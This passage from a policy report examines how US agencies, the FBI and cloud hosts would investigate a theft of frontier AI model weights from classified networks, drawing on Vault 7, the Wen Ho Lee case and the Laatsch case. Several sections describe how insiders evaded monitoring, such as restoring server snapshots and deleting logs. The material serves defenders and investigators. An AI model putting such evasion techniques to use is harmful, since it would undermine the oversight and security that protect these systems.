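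The manual's categories are a poor fit for a leak by an insider. The most serious ones are for intruders who have gained control of a computer or a user's account, and an engineer who copies the weights with a valid account has not broken in. Defenders might log the copying as "non-compliance activity", which the manual treats as less urgent than a break-in. That category covers risky conduct by authorised users, including failure to install updates. An agency that holds frontier weights could avoid this problem by adopting a local rule in advance that treats any unexplained bulk read of those files as a serious incident.

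The Intelligence Community Security Coordination Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, coordinates the defence of an information environment that many agencies share. If an attacker gets into one agency's systems, the center can warn the others and collect their reports. But an agency such as the CIA or the National Reconnaissance Office controls its own machines and decides whom to admit to its most closely held programmes.

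Some networks do not fit neatly into one row. The NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency belong to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so the annex could give either the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence responsibility for a leak from their enclaves. The Energy Department has an intelligence office with staff at the laboratories, and under the June memorandum OMB oversees the department's classified networks except those that belong to that office. It would be sensible to settle, when the model is installed, which rules apply, because two officials who both think they are in charge may give the host different instructions.

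### The case for the agency as lead

The agency can start investigating immediately because it does not need a warrant to read its own logs, and it can suspend an account or seize a workstation as soon as a supervisor approves. Its staff already have clearances and know what the network normally does, so they can tell whether a large transfer on a Sunday night was a scheduled backup. An outside team would have to ask them. The agency also decides who has a need-to-know, so it can delay an inquiry it opposes until a higher authority overrules it.

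The objection to the agency's involvement is that it may be investigating its own failure. If it gave hundreds of people access to the weight files or turned off a log to save storage, the people who made that decision could now be deciding what to examine. An administrator who took the weights might be on the response team. The agency also has a reason to keep the model running, and it can classify a report that embarrasses it as Secret.

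Intruders had access to unencrypted files at the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps the military's personnel records, from October 2025 until July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Massive Pentagon hack sees records of 2.7 million US military personnel leaked* (2026). The center then found the flaw and closed it. Its letter to those affected said that there was no sign of misuse, but that assurance is weak because the center had failed to notice nine months of theft. A classified enclave should have better monitoring than this file-sharing system did, but the best-documented loss from a classified network suggests that it may not.

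### The CIA's Vault 7 loss

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began disclosing hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence had written the tools and kept them on its own classified development network. The agency learned of the theft only through WikiLeaks, almost a year after it happened.

The CIA's director set up the task force whose findings on missing logs and ignored warning signs appeared above. In its internal report, finished in October 2017, the task force found that the unit had put building weapons ahead of securing its own systems, had no effective controls on removable media and had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another. Old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The task force also found that the agency had made no single officer responsible for keeping its information systems secure throughout their life, so nobody was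 accountable when this one failed.

The task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. If a one-terabyte model had been on that network, this range would have been too wide to show whether the model was also stolen. The CIA would have had to assume that it was, and to tell the developer so.

The criminal investigation later produced a more precise account. Prosecutors charged Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who had left the agency in November 2016. They told the jury that on 20 April 2016 he had restored a server to an earlier saved state, which gave him back administrator rights that the agency had revoked. They said he then copied backup files, returned the server to its later state and deleted logs of what he had done. The investigators reconstructed this partly from traces that survived on the machines, including the time someone last opened a backup file.

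Schulte stole the tools from backups, which is a reason for an agency that holds model weights to protect its backups as well as the live files. He also deleted logs, the kind of tampering that the hardware protection RAND recommends is meant to prevent.

The agency's poor security also helped Schulte's defence. At his first trial, in early 2020, his lawyers argued that the network's weaknesses meant many other people could have taken the files. The jury could not agree on the main charges and convicted him only of contempt of court and lying to the FBI. A second jury convicted him in July 2022 of the theft and of passing the material on. In February 2024, almost eight years after the theft, a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered separate convictions for child sexual abuse images. Weak records may therefore prevent an agency from measuring its loss and make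 it harder for prosecutors to prove who caused it.

Most of this was not meant to become public, and the task force's report stayed secret until the Justice Department used part of it at the first trial. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, released a redacted copy in June 2020. He argued in an accompanying letter that Congress had been wrong to exempt the intelligence agencies from the security rules that bind civilian departments. He had expected the agencies to protect their secrets better than the rules required.

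Wyden's argument deserves weight, but the CIA's own investigators did write a damning report on Vault 7 within about seven months. They could not recover records that the agency had never kept, and an outside investigator would have had the same difficulty. Vault 7 is therefore stronger evidence against trusting an agency to discover a leak, or to publish what it finds, than against letting it preserve the evidence.

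### Inspectors general and Congress

Supporters of agency leadership can point out that an inspector general can review the agency's inquiry. The Defense Department, the Energy Department, the CIA and the intelligence community as a whole each have an inspector general, who audits and investigates the organisation from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general have staff with security clearances and a legal right to see the agency's records, so they can get access without a long negotiation.

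The military has shown that such a review can find fault with its own people. After Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in online chat groups, the Air Force's inspector general found in 2023 that some of his colleagues had known of his suspicious behaviour and had deliberately not reported all of it. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. Its inspector general works for the Secretary of the Air Force, though, and is less independent than the inspectors general that Congress created. The review also started only after the documents had spread across the internet.

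The law also limits the more independent investigators. The CIA's director can stop an investigation by the agency's inspector general if he judges that vital national security interests require it, but he must give the intelligence committees his reasons within seven days. The Secretary of Defense has a similar power in sensitive matters. FISMA requires an independent evaluation of each agency's information security every year, but only someone the agency head has chosen may evaluate national security systems. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including those of the Defense and Energy Departments. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Their successors may be just as willing to criticise an agency, but the dismissals could also make them more cautious.

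By law, intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant intelligence failures. The Defense and Energy Departments must notify Congress of security failures or compromises of classified information that are likely to cause significant harm to national security. The committees can hold closed hearings, call witnesses and ask why a log is missing.

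These duties may not bring a weight leak to the committees' attention. The secretary judges whether the harm is significant, and a department could argue that a model is not classified information if nearly the same model is sold commercially. The committees also depend on the agency to notice the leak. In 2016 the CIA could not have told them about a theft it had not detected.

Inspectors general and committees therefore answer the objection only in part. They can examine whether the agency searched honestly and who was at fault, but they usually begin months later, after logs have expired and administrators have rebuilt the servers. An agency that wants others to believe its findings should bring in its inspector general at the start and give that office a copy of the evidence to keep. This would take little time and would also protect the agency, because the copy would make it easy to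 check any later accusation that the agency had altered the records.

### Attacks on the defenders in November 2026

The agency's defenders may have been attacked. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026), Nextgov reported in November 2026 that attackers had recently used ARTEX, an AI-driven hacking tool made by a Chinese engineer, in an intrusion targeting the Cyber Defense Command. One source described the incident as low-impact. The report did not establish who was responsible or whether the intrusion was connected to a breach of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that became public on 24 November.

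The evidence for that intrusion is thin. It comes from one outlet citing unnamed sources, and the intrusion may have done little harm. The breach at the intelligence agencies is better supported. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports that it affected an unclassified system for studying publicly available information, and that an official of the Director of National Intelligence's office told CNN that classified systems had not been disrupted. Neither report involves a classified enclave or model weights.

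Even a small intrusion at the command could matter during a leak inquiry. Its staff exchange alerts about other parts of the department, and much routine coordination happens on unclassified systems. Someone reading their messages could learn that the agency suspects a leak and which account it is watching. The inquiry should keep its discussions on a network that the suspected intruder has no known way into, though that may also be the network that takes the developer's staff longest to reach.

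A developer that had heard a rumour about its model could not learn from official statements whether it was true. At the end of November, several outlets reported a hack of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform. A Defense Department official replied that its systems were "safe, secure, and managed 24/7" and that the department does not comment on the status of its networks, according to Khaleej Times' *US military says cyber systems secure after reports of Air Force hack* (2026). The department may have good reason for its silence, because denying one hack would make a later refusal to comment look like an admission. Press accounts also disagree about when the hack was discovered. The Khaleej Times article cites a Federal News Network report that contractors had found it earlier in the year during maintenance. Reuters' sources placed the discovery within the past month, according to IBTimes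 UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked Three Years After Leaders Boasted* (2026).

### Networks owned by another government

These American rules don't give US agencies control over another country's network. If weights leaked from a British classified network, the owning department would lead the immediate response with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. MI5 and the police would investigate suspected spying. In Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate has the corresponding technical role, and the domestic security service and federal police would investigate. The United States could still be involved, because the developer or the cloud host may be American and the same model may run on American networks. The June 2026 White House memorandum lets the NSA director work with foreign governments on the security of these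 systems, in coordination with the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA's director when the partner is an intelligence or security service. PPD-41 also allows foreign counterparts to join a coordination group. Both require the other government's agreement, and that government would decide whether an American developer could see its logs.

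## The counterintelligence and criminal inquiry

Cyber defenders can contain a leak, but they cannot arrest suspects or search their homes. In the United States, the FBI has those powers over civilians, and it leads most cases in which secrets may have reached a foreign government. Before the FBI arrives, the affected agency starts the inquiry itself, under security rules written mainly for documents.

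### The agency's preliminary inquiry

A federal regulation, 32 CFR 2001.48, requires anyone who learns of a possible loss or disclosure of classified information to report it immediately. The agency must then find out what happened, correct the weakness and assess the damage. According to the text on FindLaw, it must also tell any other US agency or foreign government whose information or interests are affected. The regulation does not require the agency to tell companies, so it gives a developer no right to be warned that its model has gone missing.

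The Defense Department's information security manual, as supplemented by the U.S. Air Force (2022), requires a commander to appoint an inquiry official within three working days of discovering an incident. The official must have had no part in the incident and needs a clearance, or one-time access, at the level of the information involved. The inquiry should take no more than ten working days, though the official can ask for an extension.

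If the official finds signs of a crime or of a foreign intelligence service, all work on the inquiry must stop until the department's criminal investigators or counterintelligence staff have decided whether to take over. If they do, the official cannot resume without their agreement. This rule prevents a security manager from questioning a suspected spy too early. Ordinary network defence can continue during the pause, so cyber defenders can still suspend log deletion.

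Intelligence agencies follow the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified National Security Information*, dated 22 December 2017 (Aftergood, *DNI Updates Policy on Classified Leaks*, 2018). The agency that originated the information conducts a preliminary inquiry and notifies the inspectors general within seven business days of starting it. If it confirms a disclosure likely to damage national security, it sends the Justice Department a crimes report, in which it can recommend closing the matter, propose an internal investigation or request a criminal one.

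An agency that wants to investigate internally must wait until the Justice Department agrees or 21 days pass. In the meantime it can analyse server logs, door records, internal phone records and personnel files, and interview experts. It should not question or polygraph the suspect, seize the suspect's computer, or ask outside companies such as phone and internet providers for records about an employee.

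The permitted list covers most of the early work on a weight leak. Requests to the cloud host are less clear, because a cautious lawyer could treat it as an outside company. The agency might then wait three weeks for storage records about its own staff, unless its contract already provides them routinely.

A crimes report contains answers to up to 11 standard questions, which the Justice Department designed for leaks to the press. They include which article contained the information, whether it was accurate and whether anyone had sought permission to publish it. The question about how widely the government circulated a document also works well for weights, since investigators need a list of everyone who could read the files. The question about earlier official releases is harder to answer when the developer sells access to nearly the same model. Another question, whether the information was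 properly classified, may have no clear answer.

### The Section 811 referral

The U.S. Code's *Coordination of counterintelligence activities* requires the head of an agency to ensure that the FBI is told "immediately" of any information, whatever its origin, indicating that classified information is being, or may have been, disclosed without authorisation to a foreign power or its agent. Officials call this rule Section 811, after its place in a 1994 law that Congress passed eight months after the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow for nine years.

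The agency needs very little evidence to meet this threshold. "May have been" covers a credible tip or an unexplained copy made by someone with undeclared foreign contacts, so the agency should not wait for its ten-day inquiry to finish. But the information must be classified, and the suspected recipient must fit a definition the law borrows from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which covers foreign governments, entities they direct and control, terrorist groups and a few other categories. A criminal gang that steals weights to sell does not qualify. A private Chinese AI company qualifies only if a government directs it or it is acting as an agent of a foreign power.

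After the referral, the agency must consult the FBI on everything it does to find the source. If the FBI opens its own investigation, the agency must give FBI investigators complete and timely access to agency employees and records. That duty applies to government agencies, so it does not by itself give the FBI access to the cloud host's or the developer's files. For those, the FBI would need the company's consent, a right of access under the agency's contract with the company, or a subpoena or warrant.

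The rule against tipping off a suspect has the same limit. When the FBI opens a full espionage investigation of an executive branch employee, the employing agency must consult the FBI before it polygraphs or interrogates that person or does anything else likely to alert them. A storage administrator at Amazon or an operator employed by Triad at Los Alamos is not an executive branch employee. Agencies would be wise to apply the same caution to contractors, but the statute does not explicitly require it.

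The president can waive the main duties for a particular agency in extraordinary circumstances, and must notify the House and Senate intelligence committees within 30 days.

### Who works alongside the FBI

The military's own investigators are Army Counterintelligence Command, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service and the Air Force Office of Special Investigations. Section 811 does not change their arrangements with the FBI for people under military law, so the Air Force may lead the investigation of a suspected airman or share it with the FBI. If the leak came from a military enclave, these agencies are the most likely to alert the FBI first, because Defense Department security officials must report suspected foreign involvement to them.

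The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency supervises companies that hold facility clearances. It can establish who at a cloud host or prime contractor had a clearance and whether the company had reported problems. Its counterintelligence staff collect the companies' reports of suspicious contacts and pass serious ones to the FBI, but the agency does not prosecute crimes.

For Venado, the corresponding office is the Energy Department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence. Its staff at the laboratories know the site and the scientists, and can conduct a preliminary inquiry and advise the FBI. One of their predecessors' inquiries at Los Alamos went badly wrong, in a case that also depended on files whose classification was uncertain.

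### Whether the weights are classified

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows an official to classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence activities, and its disclosure must be likely to damage national security. The government does not obviously own a model that a developer trained with its own money for commercial customers. Storing a copy on a government disk probably does not give the government control of the model either, since the order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information.

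The best argument for classifying an unmodified model is that the government may rely on it for sensitive work. An adversary with the weights can test them privately, predict how the government's model will answer and look for inputs that mislead it. The order's categories include the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems relating to national security. This argument is reasonable, but if the weights themselves were classified, every uncleared engineer at the developer and every commercial data centre running the same file would be holding classified information. It would make more sense for an agency to classify the fact that it uses a particular model for a particular mission, its instructions to the model and its records of what users asked.

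Tuning a model on secret reports can change whether its weights are classified. The adjusted weights may retain some of the reports' content, and researchers have recovered passages of training text from language models by prompting them. Information that someone restates or generates in a new form from a classified source keeps its classification. If a tuned model can produce a secret fact without being given the document, there is a strong case that its weights contain that fact. The same would be true of nuclear weapons data, which federal law treats as restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

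Investigators should therefore ask how the agency adapted the model. Many systems fetch relevant classified documents each time a user asks a question and leave the weights as the developer delivered them. Engineers can also store the results of tuning in an adapter, a separate file of adjustments that the software applies to the original weights. The adapter then holds the classified material, and it may be a thousandth the size of the model. That makes it easier to carry out of the building, and an alarm triggered only by terabyte-sized transfers would miss it.

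Security staff treat a disk from a Secret system as Secret until someone has reviewed it, even if it holds only commercial software. Under these handling rules, a thief who takes the disk may have taken classified material, while one who copies only the model file may not have.

These distinctions have limited effect on the Section 811 duty, because an intruder who reached an enclave's storage could usually have reached the agency's prompts, logs or tuning data as well. Until investigators rule that out, classified information "may have been" disclosed, and the agency should call the FBI if there is any sign that a foreign power was involved. The duty is doubtful mainly when an authorised administrator has copied only the unmodified weights.

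Even then, the agency has other reasons to report. Section 535(b) of title 28 of the U.S. Code requires executive departments to tell the attorney general about suspected federal crimes by government employees. Defense Department policy also requires commanders to refer serious security incidents to the proper authorities, including criminal investigators where appropriate. Coverage is weakest when a contractor's employee sells unmodified weights to criminals. The agency could still call the FBI, but if it wanted to keep the matter quiet, it could argue that neither Section 811 nor Section 535(b) applied.

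The Defense Department's manual gives the official who classified the information, when consulted, 72 hours to confirm or revise the classification. This deadline helps only if someone made a classification decision in the first place. An agency could make that decision when it installs a model by stating in its classification guide how to treat the original weights, any tuned version and any adapter.

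### The charges prosecutors could bring

The FBI can investigate even if the weights are unclassified, because several federal crimes do not depend on classification. The charge affects what the government must prove and whose help it needs.

| Law | What prosecutors must prove | Unmodified commercial weights | Weights tuned on classified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act (18 U.S.C. 793 and 794) | The information relates to national defence and the government kept it closely; for Section 794, also an intent or reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Open to dispute | Strong |
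| Removal of classified material (18 U.S.C. 1924) | A government employee or contractor knowingly removed classified material to keep it somewhere unauthorised | Does not fit | Fits an insider |
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Theft of a trade secret, intending or knowing that it would benefit a foreign government | Fits, with the developer's evidence | Fits the developer's part of the model |
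| Trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Theft of a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing that it would injure the owner | Fits, with the developer's evidence | Fits the developer's part of the model |
| Computer intrusion (18 U.S.C. 1030) | Entry without authority, or into a part of the computer closed to that user | Fits an intruder | Fits an intruder, with a more serious offence available |

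The main provisions of the Espionage Act, which is older than the classification system, do not mention classified information. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the Act's phrase "national defense" broadly. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court overturned the conviction of a man who had collected information about American aircraft from public sources. A prosecutor could argue that the weights behind a military targeting tool relate to national defense and that nobody outside the developer and its customers can get them. The defense would answer that ordinary businesses use the same model and that the secret belongs to a company. No court appears to have decided whether model weights count as national defense information.

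Trade secret charges avoid this argument. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking documents about the company's AI supercomputers that were not government secrets. A similar case over weights would depend heavily on the developer, because prosecutors must show that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that its secrecy gave it economic value. The defence would probably look for weaknesses in the enclave. If administrators had shared passwords, as they did on the CIA network from which the agency's hacking tools were stolen, the defence could question whether the developer acted reasonably in leaving its most valuable file there.

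Intrusion charges are simplest against an outsider. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is authorized to open a file does not commit computer intrusion by opening it for a bad purpose. A storage administrator whose job includes reading the weight files may therefore be guilty of theft or espionage but not intrusion. Investigators can help prosecutors by preserving a record of the account's exact permissions on the day of the suspected leak, since administrators often change permissions while responding to an incident.

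### Wen Ho Lee at Los Alamos

The government has already prosecuted someone for copying valuable files off a classified network. In 1993 and 1994, Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in the weapons design division at Los Alamos, moved files of codes that simulate nuclear explosions from the laboratory's classified network to an open one, then copied them to portable tapes. The files came to about 800 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model.

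In 1995 Energy Department officials concluded that China had obtained information about the W-88, an American nuclear warhead. The department's inquiry focused on Los Alamos and then on Lee, although officials had sent the relevant information to hundreds of other recipients in the government and its contractors. The FBI opened a full investigation in May 1996 based on that inquiry, and nobody was looking for the tapes at that stage.

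The FBI did not search Lee's office computer until March 1999, nearly three years later. Agents had assumed they needed a warrant under FISA, the surveillance law described in the General Accounting Office's *FBI Intelligence Investigations*, and in 1997 Justice Department lawyers declined to take the FBI's application to the court. But Lee had signed a form accepting that the laboratory could monitor his use of its computers. When agents searched the computer, they found traces of the copying. Seven tapes were missing. Lee said he had thrown them away, and the FBI later dug through a landfill without finding them.

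Attorney General Janet Reno asked Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, to review the case. His team's report, completed in May 2000, found that the Energy Department had given the FBI a misleading account of the evidence that the W-88 information came from Los Alamos. It also criticised the FBI for neglecting the case and failing to look at the computer. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence likewise blamed the FBI for giving the inquiry too little attention, and blamed both the FBI and the Energy Department for failing to share information and follow up leads.

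The files' classification then became a problem for the prosecution. Many of them had carried the label PARD, for "protect as restricted data", which the laboratory used for computer output that nobody had reviewed in detail. The government described them as Secret or Confidential when it indicted Lee on 59 counts in December 1999. John Richter, a veteran weapons designer, testified for the defence that nearly all the information was already public. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining defence information, after about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The judge apologised to him. Prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to China.

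The case shows the danger of starting with a suspect. Other copies of a model usually exist elsewhere, so a copy found abroad does not point to a particular enclave, just as the W-88 information did not point to one laboratory. The case also shows why the agency should be able to produce a classification decision made before the leak. Jurors may reasonably wonder how a defendant could have known a file was secret if officials classified it as such only after his arrest.

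### Watching a suspect or closing the route

Lee kept his access to secrets for more than a year after the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told Energy Department officials in 1997 that the investigation no longer justified leaving him in place. In December 2000 Congress amended Section 811 to deal with this kind of confusion. The FBI's director must now give the agency head a written assessment of how the agency's actions could affect a counterintelligence investigation. The agency head uses it to decide whether to leave the suspect in place, and informs the FBI of the decision in writing. Both must keep reviewing the decision as the case develops.

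The agency head has the final say when investigators and defenders disagree. Investigators may want the suspect to keep working normally, because someone unaware of the inquiry may lead them to a handler. Defenders want to close the account and block the suspected leak route, but if they do this clumsily, the suspect may destroy evidence or leave the country.

Whether to close the route or keep watching the suspect depends mostly on whether the weights have already left the network. If they have, closing the route will not bring them back, and watching the suspect may reveal who has the copy. If they probably have not, a few more minutes of access could lose the whole model, and no arrest would make up for that. Defenders can sometimes reduce the risk without alerting anyone, for example by lowering the transfer limit on every account during announced maintenance. They could also replace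 the file the suspect can reach with an altered one, if this would not disrupt the enclave's users.

The FBI used surveillance successfully against Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. His work included setting up user monitoring on the agency's systems. In March 2025 the FBI learned that he had offered classified information to a friendly foreign government. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that he made the offer in an email that also criticised the Trump administration.

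An undercover FBI agent then posed as a representative of that government. According to *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info* (Gokmen, 2026), Laatsch transcribed classified material at his workstation in April 2025 and left a thumb drive for the agent in a public park. In May he copied more and hid it in his clothing. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026. He faces up to life in prison at his sentencing on 27 January 2027.

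Laatsch knew what the monitoring software recorded, so he copied by hand on paper instead of electronically. The FBI caught him because of an outside tip. An agency investigating a weight leak should therefore get its monitoring records from people who cannot have been involved, and should not treat a clean monitoring report as proof that a member of the monitoring team is innocent. But a thief cannot copy a trillion numbers by hand, and stealing a whole model requires moving it electronically or taking the storage device, so records kept outside the suspect's control have a better chance of showing the theft.

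The operation worked partly because the FBI was the buyer and so knew where the information was going, although Laatsch still took real secrets out of a secure building more than once. The FBI could run the same kind of operation against someone offering a model and recover the drive, but it could not easily show that the seller had kept no other copy.

### Keeping the developer uninformed

The investigators' need for secrecy may keep the developer from learning about the leak. Under the Defense Department's manual, if the lost material cannot be recovered, for instance because it is in a foreign country or on a public website, officials must classify the incident report and the location of the loss at the same level as the material itself. If classified information appears in public, staff must not confirm that it is genuine. A developer that finds its model online and asks its contact at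 the department about it may get no answer, even if the department has known for weeks.

Investigators have sound reasons not to tell the developer about the suspected leak. The suspect may have friends there, and a company that suddenly changed its passwords could alert a foreign service. But the developer may be using the same delivery process for other agencies, whose copies could also be at risk. Withholding the information is also harder to justify if prosecutors are likely to bring trade secret charges, because they will need the developer's witnesses to establish what the file was worth and how the company protected it. Briefing one cleared executive would carry less risk than a general notice, and the FBI could limit the briefing to which model is involved and what the company should preserve.

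### Damage assessment

A damage assessment is meant to determine how the loss harms national security, whoever was responsible. At the Defense Department, the official who classified the information carries out the assessment with subject experts. The department requires one in cases of espionage, lost intelligence information and disclosure through the media, and encourages one in other cases. For intelligence agencies, the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center leads the assessment or helps to organise it. If officials decide that the weights were never classified, no rule in the manual requires an assessment of the model's loss, even if the model was worth more to an adversary than most secret documents.

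Assessing the damage from a weight leak means finding out which version was taken, whether anyone had fine-tuned it on classified data, and what a user could do with it once its safeguards were removed. Prompts and logs taken with the model could reveal which problems analysts were working on. The agency can replace its own model or change procedures that an adversary might now predict, but it cannot make the stolen copy less capable. The developer has much of the expertise needed to judge that capability, which is another reason to involve it in the inquiry.

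The Defense Department aims to finish its assessments within six months of officials declaring a compromise. The assessments often follow a prosecution, but the manual allows them to begin earlier when necessary. With a frontier model, they should begin earlier, because the stolen copy is most valuable in its first months and a prosecution can take years. In Schulte's case, the second trial ended more than six years after the theft.

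Prosecutors may still resist an early written assessment, because the defence could demand it and quote any passage that minimised the harm. The assessors can reduce this risk by keeping their work separate from the investigators', though they will need the investigators' findings on what was taken. The Defense Department's manual lets the classifying official request reports of criminal and counterintelligence investigations for this purpose.

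### Classified evidence at trial

A defendant who took secrets can threaten to reveal more of them in court, a tactic lawyers call graymail. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to manage this problem. The defence must give notice before trial of the classified information it expects to disclose, and the judge decides in a closed hearing what is relevant and admissible. The government can then offer a substitute, such as a summary or a written admission of the relevant facts. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to make a defence. If the judge rejects it and the attorney general still refuses disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges.

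This procedure weakened the government's position against Lee. In the weeks before his plea, the judge ruled that classified contents of the files were relevant to the defence, so prosecutors would have had to show some of them in court or find a substitute the judge would accept.

In a case about weights, the defence would probably ask to examine the enclave's logs, how the network's defenders detected the copying, and perhaps the model itself. Prosecutors could avoid producing either copy by offering a statement that the recovered file's hash matches the one recorded at delivery. If nobody recorded a hash, or the thief altered or compressed the file, prosecutors would need an expert to explain why the two are the same model, and the defence could demand the material the expert relied on.

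The 1980 act protects only classified information. If the weights are unclassified, the developer would depend on Section 1835 of title 18, which requires courts to protect trade secrets during a prosecution and lets the owner explain under seal why it wants them kept confidential. The developer might hesitate to cooperate fully if it feared that a trial would expose more of its model than the theft had.

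### The FBI's capacity

No other agency can easily replace the FBI in this role. The FBI can combine FISA surveillance with search warrants and arrests anywhere in the country, and it has long experience with espionage cases. It arrested Laatsch less than three months after the tip about him.

The FBI's current capacity is hard to judge because it does not publish how many people it assigns to foreign spying. According to FBI figures that Senator Mark Warner, a political opponent of the administration, released in October 2025, nearly a quarter of the bureau's agents were working on immigration enforcement. In early 2026 the press reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had dismissed about a dozen agents and other staff from a counterintelligence squad in Washington. Neither report shows how long a weight leak would wait for attention.

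The FBI has also had trouble protecting its own systems. In March 2026 it confirmed that it had found suspicious activity on its networks. According to press accounts, the affected system was unclassified but held surveillance records and personal details of people under investigation. As with the reported intrusion at the Cyber Defense Command, an intruder could learn whom investigators are watching. The agency should ask the FBI to keep the suspect's name off unclassified systems until an arrest.

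If the FBI is slow to assign agents, the agency cannot search for the source on its own, because Section 811 requires it to consult the FBI on each step. The agency can still secure the evidence and ask the FBI to name the agent and the forensic examiner who will handle the case.

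## The cloud host's logs and its duty to assist

When an agency keeps a model in a cloud company's classified region, some of the evidence the agency and the FBI need belongs to the company. The company runs the buildings, the disks and the software that divides the machines among customers. The agency or its prime contractor runs the software on the agency's share of the machines. Investigators usually need records from both sides to find out whether someone copied the weights.

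### What the host and the customer each see

The cloud host's control system logs each command to create a server, copy a disk or change a permission, along with the account that issued it. Its storage equipment can measure how much data a server read. Its network equipment records which machines exchanged data, when and how much, though usually not the contents. The host also has records of its own cleared operators, including their shifts, the commands they ran and the disks they replaced.

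The cloud host generally doesn't know what data it stores. It may see a one-terabyte disk, for example, without knowing that the disk holds a frontier model. The agency knows because its engineers loaded the file. The agency's logs also cover events inside its servers, such as logins, opened files and questions to the model. The agency can tell which person uses an account and whether anyone approved the work.

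Under Defense Department security guides, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024), an agency that uses a cloud service must collect its logs centrally and write any extra requirements into its contract with the host. An agency that wants the host to keep storage records for two years therefore needs to put this in the contract before an incident occurs.

Suppose the host's log shows an account copying a disk at 2.10 on a Sunday morning and then sharing the copy with a second account. To the host, this looks like any of the thousands of backups its customers make. But the agency's inventory shows that the disk holds the weights, its staff records show that the account's owner was on leave, and nobody can find a work order. Together, these are strong evidence of an unauthorised copy. The agency might never have noticed the copy from its own file logs.

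| How someone could copy the weights | What the host's records show | What the agency's records show | What investigators learn from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user copies the files from inside a server | The size, time and destination of the traffic | Who logged in and which files they opened | Whether the traffic carried the weights, and who sent it |
| An administrator duplicates a whole disk | The command, the account and where the copy went | What the disk held, who used the account and who approved the work | Whether the copy was a routine backup |
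| One of the host's operators copies the storage underneath | The operator's session and commands | Use of the encryption keys, if the agency controls them | Whether anyone could have read the copy |
| A technician removes a disk | The maintenance ticket, serial number and destruction record | Which data was in that storage and whether it was encrypted | Whether readable weights left the building |

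The agency would find it hardest to detect a copy made by one of the host's operators, because the only direct record may be the host's own. Encrypting the weights helps if only the agency controls the keys. But a running model's weights are usually decrypted in the servers' memory, where someone who controls the physical machine may be able to read them unless the hardware also encrypts the memory.

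To match the host's records with the agency's, investigators need an identifier that appears in both, such as a disk number or an account name. Network addresses are less reliable because cloud systems reuse them, and an address may belong to a different server an hour later. The two sets of records also have to cover overlapping periods. If the host keeps network records for 30 days and the agency keeps file logs for a year, investigators can match only the last 30 days.

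### The Defense Department's cloud clause

The department's contract rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), include clause 252.239-7010, *Cloud Computing Services* (2023). That version was still in the rules in May 2026. It has no exception for classified systems, so it can apply to a host's Secret region.

The host must report all cyber incidents related to its service, but the clause sets no deadline. It defines a cyber incident as an action taken through computer networks that compromises a system or its information, or could harm them. Compromise includes cases where someone *may* have copied information to unauthorised media, so the host does not need proof of theft before it reports. But an employee who carries a disk out of the building may not have used a network, and the host could argue that it had nothing to report. A separate paragraph requires the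 host to help with "spillage", meaning classified or other controlled information that ends up on a system not approved for it.

After discovering an incident, the host must preserve images of all known affected systems named in its report, along with the relevant monitoring and network data. It must keep them for at least 90 days after submitting the report, so that the department has time to request them. This requirement sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary logs, so it does not protect anything the host deleted before the discovery. In the Vault 7 case, the discovery came almost a year after the theft. The words "known affected" also let the host decide first which systems were affected. If it reports a compromised administrator's account but believes that the storage system is unaffected, it does not have to image the storage system.

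The department can correct that judgement, because the host must give it access on request to any additional information or equipment needed for forensic analysis. This is probably the department's most useful right when investigating a weight leak, since it can extend to the host's control system and its operators' session logs. The clause does not cover what happens when several agencies share the equipment, and one of them may refuse to let another's examiners access it.

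If the department decides to assess the damage, its contracting officer (the official who manages the contract) will ask the host for the material it preserved. The host does not have to work out what a thief could do with the model. For legally authorised investigations and audits, the host must also give the government or "its authorized representatives" access to the data, the buildings and the employees who worked on the contract.

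The host must promptly tell the contracting officer if a third party requests access to the government's data, even if the request is a subpoena or warrant from another federal agency. This could expose a covert FBI inquiry, because the contracting office may include the suspect's colleagues. The FBI could ask a judge to forbid the notice, where the law allows that, or ask a trusted official at the agency to request the records under the contract.

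A prime contractor must put the same clause into any subcontract that involves cloud services. When Palantir is the prime contractor and Amazon Web Services is the host, the duties should therefore apply to Amazon.

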